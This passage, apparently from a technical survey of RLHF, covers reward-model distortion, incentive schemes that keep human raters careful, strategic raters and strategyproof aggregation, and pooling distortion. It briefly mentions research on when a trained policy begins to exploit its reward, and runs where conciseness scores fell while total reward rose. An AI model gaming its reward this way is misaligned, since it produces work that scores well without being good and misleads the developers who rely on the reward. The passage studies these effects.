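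These losses look much worse than the 5% in the worked example, and a shared budget of effort may not be the main reason. A rubric that rewards including many points encourages long answers, which are less concise by definition. In Wang and Huang's model, each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, so work on completeness cannot directly reduce conciseness. Rating the neglected quality may not prevent the loss. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes training runs in which the rubrics included criteria for conciseness, but the score on those criteria declined steadily while the total reward rose.

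### Has anyone tested the index?

The studies of rubrics observed which qualities suffered after training. To test the distortion index, an experimenter would have to predict them beforehand. The experimenter could decide on a list of qualities and their importance, build several reward models that each omit a different quality, and calculate the indices before training a policy on each model. Independent judges would then score all the qualities. The comparison should include a policy trained on the complete list, because the theory predicts a shortfall from the best allocation, which can occur even when an unrated quality improves during training.

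Nadaf (2026) proposes a simpler version of this test in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models. The test leaves out one quality, trains a policy and checks whether that quality degrades. Nadaf lists it as not yet run, and no one appears to have published it since. The library includes a "distortion index", but redefines it as a score of how poorly a set of probes covers each quality, without using $\lambda$ or the principal's weights. A neglected quality gets a high value in the library's index but a low value in the original.

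The nearest published test concerns a related prediction. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how much a reward model rewarded features such as headers, lists and closing summaries, and forecast how a 1.7-billion-parameter policy would respond. They fixed their forecasts before 54 training runs. One forecast used the "price" of each feature, the drop in score when they deleted it from a response, which is close to the $r_i$ of the index. The other used the covariance, over the policy's current responses, between each feature and the change in reward, as in the covariance rule.

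After 200 steps, the covariance forecast explained 82% of the changes in headers, lists and length, and the price forecast explained 50%. Most of the difference came from length, which had no price of its own because the experimenters could not delete it as they could a header. These figures exclude two of the eight edited reward models, under a rule set in advance, because they sent response length out of control. The prices also did not add up. Deleting headers and bold type lowered reward by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all of them lowered it by 0.49. The index requires a single weight per quality, so it would miss such interactions.

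Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the gap between the trained reward and the judgement of stronger reward models. Their covariance ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps (rank correlation 0.94), but by step 200 the ranking of their artificial edits had reversed. *SimHack* (2026), which predicts when a policy will begin to exploit its reward, found that the same starting policy can begin at very different times under different training recipes. An index calculated once from the reward model may therefore be better at identifying the early direction of training than at identifying which qualities are missing at the end.

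## Raters who are paid for careful work

Like the policy, the rater in RLHF is an agent that may neglect what nobody measures. A developer who pays per comparison can count the comparisons but cannot see whether the rater read both responses. Guessing is faster than reading, so a rater who cares only about pay has a reason to guess.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater's care with one number, $\eta$, the share of items the rater judges carefully. The rater picks at random on the rest, which is equivalent to flipping a careful rater's labels with probability $(1-\eta)/2$. The developer therefore needs $1/\eta^2$ times as many ratings as it would from a fully careful rater. It should be willing to pay up to four times as much per rating for a rater who judges every item carefully as for one who does so on half the items.

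### The bonus condition

Suppose the developer hides ten questions with known answers in a batch and pays a bonus $m$, on top of a base wage, to anyone who gets at least eight right. Care costs the rater $k$ over the whole batch, in time and tedium. A rater who is indifferent to risk prefers care to guessing if

$$m\,P_{\text{care}} - k \;\ge\; m\,P_{\text{guess}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m \ge \frac{k}{P_{\text{care}} - P_{\text{guess}}},$$

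where each $P$ is a probability of passing. A careful rater who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 93%, and a guesser passes with probability 5%. The bonus must therefore be at least 1.14 times the cost of care. With only two check questions, both of which the rater must get right, the probabilities are 81% and 25%, and the bonus must be 1.79 times the cost.

Raters can also be careful on some items and guess on others. If the cost is proportional to the share of items they read, a rater offered a bonus of $1.14k$ does best by reading about 94% of the items, because reading the rest would raise the expected bonus by less than it costs. Full care requires a bonus of $1.45k$.

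Adding check questions can make this worse. With 100 questions, a pass mark of 80 and the same bonus of $1.14k$, the rater reads only about 90% of the items and still passes about 97% of the time. A longer test measures care more accurately, but the rater can also aim just above the pass mark with less risk of failing, so the developer has to raise the mark as the test gets longer.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, worked out how much this costs the developer. If raters' effort were fixed above the pass mark, their chance of failing would fall exponentially with the number of checks $n$. Because raters choose their effort, that chance falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. Failures add to the developer's costs because raters dislike risk and want compensation for the chance of missing the bonus. The developer's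 shortfall, compared with being able to observe care directly, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$.

Paying in proportion to the number of right answers does better than a bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the shortfall under proportional pay shrinks as $1/n$, and that no other contract has a faster rate. Going from 10 checks to 1,000 divides the shortfall by about 17 under a bonus and by 100 under proportional pay, ignoring constants. In the ten-question example, $0.25k$ per right answer is just enough for full care, since each careful answer earns as much as the last. The standard deviation of a careful rater's pay is $0.24k$, against $0.37k$ with the bonus of $1.45k$. However, Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that the bonus's pass mark gives the developer clearer control over how careful the rater will be.

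### Check questions that raters cannot spot

All of this assumes that raters don't know which questions count. If they do, they can answer those carefully and guess on the rest. The two pass probabilities in the bonus condition are then nearly equal, so hardly any bonus is large enough to satisfy the condition.

Surveys often use checks that are easy to spot, such as an item that tells people to select the second response. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a good check has a clear answer and looks like any other item. They look for such items by keeping the pairs on which a reward model's preference is strongest. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's preference matched the recorded choice for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by preference strength.

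They tested these checks on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were checks. Participants earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both checks right. Half the participants got checks selected by the reward model, and the other half got the same two pairs with an explicit instruction about which response to select.

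| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both checks | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden checks separated accurate from inaccurate raters somewhat better. The experiment does not show that the bonus made raters more careful, because every rater was offered it. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the results may not apply to the close comparisons that make up much of a preference dataset.

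### Expert review and repeated questions

Close comparisons may have no clear answer to check a rater against. A developer can ask an expert to judge a sample of the same items, but two careful people often disagree. Suppose that the expert and a careful rater each choose the better response 73% of the time, as Bradley-Terry raters do at a reward gap of 1. They then agree on 61% of items. A rater who reads only 80% of the items and guesses on the rest agrees with the expert on 58.5%. The expert would have to judge about 2,100 items for these two agreement rates to differ by two standard errors.

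Real datasets contain some easier pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the errors of any possible test, even one that uses the true preference probabilities. On three of four datasets, a test needs 100 to 500 inspected items per rater to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them. The developer might do as well to hire the expert as the rater, but would then need a way to check the expert's work.

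Their alternative is to show the rater some items twice and count how often the two answers match. If a careful rater gives different answers with probability $\delta/2$, the match rate is

$$\frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the rate is 95% for a fully careful rater and 86% for one who reads 80% of the items. About 60 repeated items are enough to separate these two rates by two standard errors. The method needs no expert, and it does not penalise a rater for having unusual preferences.

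Paying for consistency depends on careful people being consistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues found many contradictions even among raters who passed attention checks. A worse problem is that careless raters can be consistent too. In the model they choose at random, but a rater who always chooses the longer response is perfectly consistent without reading anything. A bonus for matching answers would pay this rater more than a careful one, so the scheme could replace random error with a systematic distortion. Mixing in check questions where the shorter response is clearly better would catch this particular shortcut.

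### Inferring care from two models

Neither method suits ordinary users of a chatbot, who write their own prompts and would not answer the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing each user two responses from different models, one of which is known to be better on average. If careful judges prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

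$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12).$$

With $\mu = 0.74$, an attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and one who clicks at random picks it about 25 times. The developer must get $\mu$ from another source, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$ or mostly guessing with $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li propose estimating $\mu$ from a few tens of comparisons labelled by experts.

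They simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, with a reward model supplying the attentive choices. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, either on all the data or on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table gives the trained model's win rate against its starting version. In the last column, the filter used the users' true attentiveness.

| Models shown to users | $\mu$ | All users | Filtered | Filtered by true attentiveness |
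|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 7 billion and 8 billion, different families | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Same 7-billion model twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, attentive and random users are indistinguishable, so the filter has no effect. It also gives low scores to attentive users who prefer the weaker model's style, perhaps because it flatters less, and the simulation included no such users. Filtering does not change how users behave, because they do not know about it and lose nothing by clicking at random. Cai and Li suggest that credits or badges could encourage attentive feedback.

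### Paying raters to agree with each other

A developer without known answers can also compare raters with one another, an approach economists call *peer prediction*. In the simplest version, each rater earns $t$ whenever their choice matches another rater's on the same pair. Two careful raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, while a guesser agrees with anyone on 50%. If the others are careful, a rater who is careful too earns an extra $0.32t$ per pair on average, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to be careful if care costs each rater less than that.

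Choosing the longer response is also an equilibrium. If all raters do it, they always agree and earn the full $t$ without the effort of reading, so they are all better off than if they had been careful. According to *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), a paper on peer prediction with trusted spot checks, the same problem arises in several more elaborate schemes whenever raters can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe. Making careful reporting the equilibrium that raters prefer takes at least as many spot checks as a simpler scheme without peer comparison.

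Honesty is a separate problem from effort. In the business-plan example, 62% of raters prefer the flattering answer. A rater who has read both answers and noticed the flaw will therefore match a random colleague 62% of the time by choosing the flattering answer, and 38% of the time by choosing the other one. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) acknowledges that payments for agreement can lead people to suppress a view they expect to be in the minority. It argues that this can be avoided under a condition that is natural for pairwise comparisons, roughly that raters expect others to see what they see. That seems reasonable when raters know little about each other's tastes, but not when everyone knows that people like praise.

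Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, put both choices into one principal-agent model. Each rater decides how much effort to make and whether to report the result truthfully, and the model of preferences matches the one behind ordinary reward modelling. They name three properties that a payment scheme should have:

- *Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility* concerns equilibria like the one above, in which raters report without having informed themselves.
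- *$\omega$-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility* concerns truthfulness. In its standard form, without the $\omega$, Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility means that honest reporting is a rater's best response when the others are honest, given the rater's beliefs about what they have seen.
- *Effort competitiveness* concerns the choice of effort, which truthfulness alone does not settle, since a rater can honestly report an impression formed at a glance.

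Simple payment for agreement lacks the first property and, for the rater who noticed the flaw, the second. Manyika and colleagues propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties, but they have not yet done so.

Research has made more progress on truthfulness alone. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) designs payments for comparisons that make honest reporting a strict equilibrium, by grouping three related pairs. Suppose a rater says that A beats B. If A is better, a colleague is more likely to say that C beats B than that C beats A. The payment therefore rewards the rater if the colleague says that C beats B, and deducts the same amount if the colleague says that C beats A. If raters always pick the first response in each pair, the reward and deduction cancel and they earn nothing. The method requires preferences that mostly fit on a single scale,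 as in the Bradley-Terry model. If raters share a taste for flattery, their flattering choices also fit on such a scale.

### Raters who lean on AI suggestions

Many labelling platforms now show the rater an AI model's suggested answer to confirm or correct. A rater can then do well on check questions by accepting every suggestion. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a rater who copies it passes the ten-question test with probability 98.8%. Even if a careful rater would catch every error, care raises the chance of passing by only 1.2 percentage points, so the bonus must be 87 times the cost of care. With a 99% accurate AI, it must be about 8,800 times the cost. Requiring ten correct answers out of ten lowers these multiples to 2.5 and 10.5, but they still grow as the AI improves.

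Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no payment based only on the accuracy of the rater's answers avoids this growth. In their model the AI errs with probability $p$, and a rater who makes effort $e$ catches an error with probability $q(e)$. The final answer is right with probability

$$1 - p\,\big(1 - q(e)\big),$$

so effort affects accuracy only through the factor $p$. If pay is linear in accuracy and raters are indifferent to risk, sustaining a given level of effort costs at least an amount proportional to $1/p$. For any other rule under which better answers never reduce pay, including bonuses and random spot checks, the lower bound for such raters is proportional to $\log(1/p)$.

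When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the bound for linear pay rises a hundredfold, while the general bound rises only threefold. "Collapse" is a strong word for logarithmic growth, but the general result is only a lower bound, so actual costs may be higher. The benefit of catching errors also falls in proportion to $p$, so a developer may be content to let raters copy a very accurate AI unless its rare mistakes are serious.

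Where they are costly, Yin and colleagues propose *sentinel* tasks, on which the developer knows the right answer and deliberately shows a wrong suggestion. Each task is a sentinel with probability $\rho$, and the rater earns a bonus $b$ for getting a sentinel right. For raters who are indifferent to risk, the best effort satisfies

$$\rho\, b\, q'(e) = c'(e),$$

where $c(e)$ is the cost of effort. The AI's error rate has dropped out. If $q(e) = e$ and $c(e) = e^2/2$, the rater chooses $e = \rho b$. To get an effort of 0.8 with one sentinel in ten tasks, the developer sets a bonus of 8 and pays 0.64 per task on average. Paying for every correct answer instead would take a reward of $0.8/p$, which is 80 per task when the AI errs 1% of the time.

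Sentinels, like other check questions, have to look like ordinary tasks. Yin and colleagues suggest creating them by altering the AI's output or by reusing its past mistakes that people have since corrected. Past mistakes are harder to recognise as sentinels because they are real errors, but their supply is limited. If the artificial errors were too obvious, raters would learn to look for obvious errors.

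They tested how much money a developer could save when using labels to estimate a statistic. One dataset is a survey on the approval of messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election, and the other concerns the structure of proteins. They compared their method, which jointly chooses the sentinel rate, the bonuses and the items to label, with three standard methods that paid for an effort of 0.8. For the same precision, their method cost about 80% less on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data.

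The experiments calculated raters' effort from the formulas $q(e) = e$ and $c(e) = e^2/2$, which also determined what each method cost, and no one was actually paid to label anything. The savings are therefore what sentinels would achieve if people responded to bonuses exactly as the model assumes. Both datasets also include recorded outcomes that serve as the right answers, but in RLHF someone must first decide which response is better.

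### Bias in the reference

Each of these schemes pays for, or selects for, agreement with a reference, which may be an answer key, an expert, a stronger model, other raters or the rater's own earlier choice, so a biased reference biases the incentive. Suppose three of the ten check questions have a flattering answer marked as correct. A careful rater who picks the truly better response 90% of the time then passes with probability 14% instead of 93%, and can get back to 93% by learning to prefer flattery on such questions. This could easily happen when a reward model selects the checks, because its most confident predictions may include some that are wrong.

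Paying raters to agree with an unbiased reference can also discourage careful work if the raters are biased. Suppose an expert picks the accurate answer to the business-plan question 73% of the time, while careful raters pick it 38% of the time. They agree on 44% of such prompts, but a rater who tosses a coin agrees with the expert on 50%, so paying for agreement on these prompts rewards raters for not reading. The payments would improve the ratings only if raters could learn from the checks what the expert looks for, so the developer would have to explain the right answers as well as score the ratings.

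Without an outside reference, even a well-designed payment can recover only some of what raters know. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that paying people to agree elicits common knowledge, meaning what they all know that they all know, and that little more is possible without either verification or restrictions on what information people may hold. A flaw that only a few raters notice in a business plan is not common knowledge. Extra care from the other raters does not help either, since the flattering answer wins 56% of the votes when raters toss a coin on half of these prompts and 62% when they read every one carefully.

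## Raters who want to steer the policy

The payment schemes above assume that a rater cares about money and effort but not about what the policy will do, yet some raters do care about the policy. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of labellers who misreport their preferences so that a language model reinforces narratives they favour. Such a rater may read every response carefully and still vote for the one they like less, because they expect that vote to move the policy in the direction they want.

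Suppose three raters jointly choose one setting of the policy, such as how cautious it should be, and their ideal settings are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the developer averages honest reports, the setting is 0.5. The rater who wants 0.9 can get it by reporting 2.1, since $(0.2 + 0.4 + 2.1)/3 = 0.9$.

If the developer takes the median instead, the setting is 0.4, even if one rater reports 2.1. That rater could move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which would lower it. The rater who wants 0.2 could only raise it, and the rater who wants 0.4 already has it. The median is *strategyproof*, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

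When all raters are honest, the median produces a slightly higher total loss than the average. If each rater's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, the total is 0.29 under the median and 0.26 under the average. The total under the average rises to 0.74 when one rater manipulates it, so the median's protection against manipulation is worth the small extra loss here.

The other raters could retaliate. If the developer accepts only reports between 0 and 1, averaging has a Nash equilibrium in which the raters report 0, 0.2 and 1. The resulting setting is 0.4, the median of the settings they actually want. Without limits on the reports there is no equilibrium, because the raters who want 0.2 and 0.9 keep answering each other's exaggerations with larger ones.

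RLHF raters choose between responses instead of reporting numbers, but how often they choose one kind of response still reflects how strongly they prefer it. A rater can exaggerate a preference by choosing that kind more consistently than an honest Bradley-Terry rater would.

### How one rater can ruin the result

In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, $k$ raters each label a fixed set of $n$ comparisons. Rater $i$ values a response by a weighted sum of its features,

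$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta_i$ the rater's weights. An honest rater votes according to the Bradley-Terry model with the weights $\theta_i$. A strategic rater picks other weights and votes as if they were real. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters. Unlike the attackers who corrupt labels arbitrarily, these raters want a policy they like, and any damage to the others is a side effect.

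In a small example, one rater values only brevity and another values only detail, each with a weight of 1. Response A has 0.5 of each quality, and response B has 0.75 of brevity and no detail. If both raters vote honestly, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first rater votes as if detail had a weight of −1, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

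The damage can be much larger in their next example, which concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method by Zhong and colleagues that maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' total reward. Suppose nine raters value response A at about 0.111 each and response B at 0, while a tenth values A at 0 and B at 0.01. A should win, with a total value of 0.9999 against 0.01 for B. B also has a lot of a feature that none of the raters care about. The tenth rater votes as if that feature mattered as much as the model allows, which raises B's reported total to 0.99995. B then wins narrowly, and the group loses 99% of the value it could have had, while the tenth rater gains 0.01. Replacing the 0.01 with a smaller value can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

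More ratings would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited data. But the example works only if one rater can claim as much intensity as the other nine combined. If each of the nine valued A at 1, the same lie would leave A ahead by 9 to 1.

### Why strategyproof methods serve raters badly

A developer might respond by insisting on a strategyproof method. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every such method has a worst-case loss in average reward of at least

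$$\frac{k-1}{k},$$

when the best achievable average is close to 1. The loss is two-thirds with 3 raters, 90% with 10 and 99% with 100, and it does not depend on the number of ratings.

The proof converts elections into RLHF problems. It uses one prompt with $m$ possible responses and gives each response its own feature, so that raters' weights can put the responses in any order. Each rater's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice $1-\delta$, and each later choice $\delta(m-j)$, where $j$ is its rank and $\delta$ is tiny. An RLHF method that turns these raters' votes into a response is then a voting rule, and the rule is strategyproof if the method is.

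The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, implies that any deterministic, strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible outcomes is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite. So a deterministic, strategyproof method for choosing a response must either have a dictator or never produce more than two of the responses.

A dictator's favourite response may be everyone else's last choice, even when everyone else's favourite is the dictator's second choice. Choosing the dictator's favourite then gives the group a total welfare of 1, when the second choice would have given almost $k$. If the method can instead produce only two responses, all the raters may consider both nearly worthless. In either case the group gets at most about $1/k$ of the welfare it could have had, so Kleine Buening and colleagues also state the result as a welfare ratio of at most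 $1/k$.

Choosing at random does not avoid the bound. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to a fixed pair of outcomes. Suppose ten raters have ten different favourites, each worth 1 to one rater and almost nothing to the rest, and they all value the same compromise at 0.99. A randomly chosen dictator never picks the compromise, so the average reward is about 0.1 instead of 0.99. A rule limited to a fixed pair will usually miss the compromise too if many responses could have been the compromise.

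The ratio of $1/k$ is also achievable when no reward is negative and ratings are unlimited. Random dictatorship gives each rater a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite policy, which is worth at least as much to them as the best policy for the group. The expected total reward across raters is therefore at least $1/k$ of the best total.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the theorem by restricting the problem to cases where the average feature values that policies can achieve form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with one dimension per feature. The policy can then set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. For any given weights, the best policy sets every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative weight to its minimum. Only the signs of the weights matter, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating the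 size of a weight.

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs algorithm fits weights to each rater's votes by maximum likelihood and draws a confidence region around them. For every way of picking one set of weights from each region, it takes the median of each weight separately across raters. It then scores each policy by the lowest value the policy gets under any of these sets of medians, and returns the policy with the highest score. In the example with ten raters, nine put no weight on the irrelevant feature, so its median weight is 0 whatever the tenth rater claims.

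With unlimited ratings, the method is exactly strategyproof. If a rater likes a feature and its median weight is positive, the rater already has what they want. If the median is negative, the rater's honest report is already positive, and exaggerating it would not move the median across zero.

With a finite number of ratings, estimation errors can change the sign of a median by accident, and a rater might gain by anticipating this. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gain from lying is at most of order

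$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of ratings from each rater, and $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly rater $i$'s comparisons cover the possible policies. Most guarantees in this field require good coverage only of the best policy. This one requires it for every policy, because a lie could lead to any of them.

The loss in average reward is at most of order

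$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy alone. The bound holds for honest raters and for raters who follow any weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 10 raters to 1,000 divides the first by 10, but each rater must then supply 10,000 times as many ratings to keep the second from growing.

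The $\sqrt{d/k}$ term comes from a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as the number of raters grows. This holds if the weights are distributed symmetrically but can fail if they are skewed. For example, suppose answers can include jokes, tables and follow-up questions, and the policy sets how often each appears, from −1 (never) to 1 (always). Each of three raters strongly wants a different feature (a weight of 3) and mildly dislikes the other two (−1 each). The median weight on every feature is −1, so the policy drops all three and each rater gets −1. The average weight on every feature is ⅓, so a policy based on averages would always include all three and each rater would get 1. The gap would be the same with a thousand raters of each type.

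Under a strategyproof rule, no rater can gain by lying alone, but two raters may still gain by trading votes. In this example, the rater who wants jokes and the rater who wants tables can agree to support both. Both features then have positive medians, and each of these raters gets 3 instead of −1, while the rater who wants follow-up questions gets −5.

The box assumption fails whenever qualities compete, as brevity and detail do. The sizes of the weights then matter again, and a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose an answer must be either brief or detailed, and the developer chooses whichever has the higher median weight. Three raters put weights of 2, 1 and 3 on brevity, and 1, 3 and 2.5 on detail. The medians are 2 for brevity and 2.5 for detail, so the answer is detailed. If the first rater claims a weight of 5 on brevity, the median for brevity rises to 3 and the answer is brief,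 which is the outcome that rater prefers.

### How much the floor matters in practice

The floor of $(k-1)/k$ applies when a developer requires that no rater could gain by lying, whatever the raters want. Few developers need a guarantee that strong. Without it, a developer can choose a method that serves honest raters well and accept that some raters could manipulate it. The proof also uses extreme preference profiles, in which everyone else ranks a dictator's favourite last, or ten people agree only on their second choice. The theorem doesn't estimate the loss when raters mostly agree.

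To manipulate the policy, a rater must also care about the result, have some idea how the others will vote, and understand how votes affect training. Someone who labels a small share of a large dataset usually has little influence. The theory is more relevant to a narrow topic with few ratings, or to a product whose users know that their feedback shapes the model. In such cases organised groups are a more plausible threat than a lone rater, but strategyproofness, as defined here, covers only lone raters.

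Payments offer another way around the theorem. Several researchers have extended the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism to RLHF, according to Kleine Buening and colleagues. Under this mechanism, each participant pays for the harm their report does to the others. In the example with two raters, the lie about detail leaves the other rater 0.5 worse off. The liar would owe 0.5 and end up with 0.25, less than the 0.5 from honesty. Honest raters may owe money too, since the rater who likes detail moves the policy from B to A and must pay 0.25 for it.

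These payments place demanding requirements on raters. Each rater must value the policy in money and have utility equal to that value minus the payment, which economists call *quasi-linear* utility. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a further condition, *cyclic monotonicity*, under which total value must not rise if several kinds of rater pass their outcomes around in a circle. When utility is quasi-linear, payments can make a rule truthful only if the rule meets this condition. The paper also describes mechanisms learned by neural networks that are trained with a penalty on *regret*, the most anyone could gain by lying. The search for profitable lies can miss the most profitable ones, so a learned mechanism may look more truthful than it is. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments of this kind often impractical.

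### What pooling costs when everyone is honest

Raters who disagree cause a separate problem even if none of them lies. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's votes, as if they came from a single person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by the *distortion*. This is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility, given unlimited comparisons. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user votes according to the Bradley-Terry model with precision $c$.

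Some distortion is unavoidable if each user supplies only one comparison. No method can then guarantee a distortion below

$$D(c) = \frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 at a precision of 1, 2.5 at 5 and 5.0 at 10. The reason is that votes understate strong preferences. At a precision of 5, suppose 2.5% of users value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group chooses A over any alternative 99.3% of the time, and the large group chooses the alternative 51.2% of the time. Every pair of responses then splits the votes evenly, so no method can pick out A, although it is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other response.

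RLHF can do far worse than this floor. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, A, B and C, in which a tiny minority of users values only B. The majority values C at 1, A at $1/c$ and B at 0. C appears in the comparisons much more often than A or B, so A and B are compared almost only with C.

If the precision is 10 and the minority is one user in 5,000, A beats C in 0.022% of comparisons, mostly because of random errors by the majority. B beats C in 0.025%, mostly because the minority prefers B. If C appears 100,000 times as often as A or B, these two percentages almost entirely determine the fitted rewards, and B gets a higher reward than A. Yet the average user values A at 0.1 and B at 0.0002. In a direct comparison, 73% of users would choose A over B, but the data contain hardly any such comparisons.

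This would do no harm if the policy could switch to C, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting policy almost never produces C and divides its responses evenly between A and B. Within the KL budget, the trained policy can move freely between A and B but cannot reach C, so RLHF puts nearly all the probability on B. The resulting average utility is about 1/500 of what it could be. In a similar case at a precision of 5, with one user in 40 in the minority, average utility is lower by a factor of 7.8. The worst-case distortion grows at least exponentially in $c$.

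Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all the probability on the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons, which voting theorists call the *Borda* winner. The distortion is then at most $D(c)^2$, or about 25 at a precision of 10.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Gölz and colleagues show that *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method by Munos and colleagues, avoids the exponential loss. The method sets up a game between two policies instead of fitting a reward. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff is the probability that a random user prefers its response minus the probability that the user prefers the other. Both policies must stay within the same KL budget. The method returns a policy that plays a Nash equilibrium of this game.

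The game is symmetric and one side's gain is the other's loss, so the equilibrium policy $\pi_N$ wins at least half its comparisons against any allowed opponent. That includes $\pi^\star$, the allowed policy with the highest average utility. Let $U$ be average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that the share of users who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ satisfies

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{c}{4}\,U(y) - \big(\sigma(c) - \tfrac12\big)\,U(y').$$

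Averaging over the responses of $\pi_N$ and $\pi^\star$ makes the left side at least zero. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{U(\pi^\star)}{U(\pi_N)} \le \frac{c/4}{\sigma(c) - \frac12} = D(c),$$

which matches the floor exactly. The guarantee holds for any starting policy, KL budget and mix of comparisons. At a precision of 10, the Nash policy's average utility is therefore at most about 5 times lower than the best. In the example above it would favour A, because A wins the direct comparison with B.

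Nash learning cannot be strategyproof with more than a few raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best average utility. At a precision of 1, the Nash policy always achieves at least 92%.

The exponential loss for RLHF depends on comparisons that differ greatly from what the starting policy produces, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues took up that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), studying RLHF with *reward clipping*, which keeps the fitted rewards within set limits. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is of order $cB$ up to logarithmic factors. Here $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the starting policy.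 Without a mismatch, the distortion is of order $c$, the best possible up to a constant.

Because $B$ is a logarithm, even large mismatches have a limited effect. A thousandfold difference gives a $B$ of 6.9, and a millionfold difference only doubles it. The mismatch is small when developers collect votes on their starting policy's own responses, but it may be much larger when they reuse public comparisons of other models' responses. The reply does not remove the case for Nash learning in that case.

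### When pooled RLHF is strategyproof

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study pooled RLHF with strategic raters. As in the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, each rater's utility is a weighted sum of features. The trained model chooses between two responses at a time, on questions drawn from the same distribution as the training comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that everyone fares as well, on average, as under a lottery that draws a random rater for each question and copies that rater's vote. This result at first seems to contradict the impossibility theorem.

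A rater can gain influence in this lottery by exaggerating. Suppose one of ten equally weighted raters prefers response A by 1. At a precision of 1, the rater votes for A 73% of the time when voting honestly. Voting as if the gap were 3 raises this to 95%, which raises the policy's probability of choosing A by 2.2 percentage points. Claiming a larger gap always raises that probability further, so the rater has no best report.

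The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as raters become more precise. At a precision of 5, an honest rater votes for A 99.3% of the time, and exaggerating can add at most 0.07 points. In the deterministic limit, honest raters always vote for the response they prefer. They can't exaggerate, and voting the other way would only hurt them, so pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof. The gap from this limit shrinks exponentially with precision, though slowly for raters who are almost indifferent on some questions.

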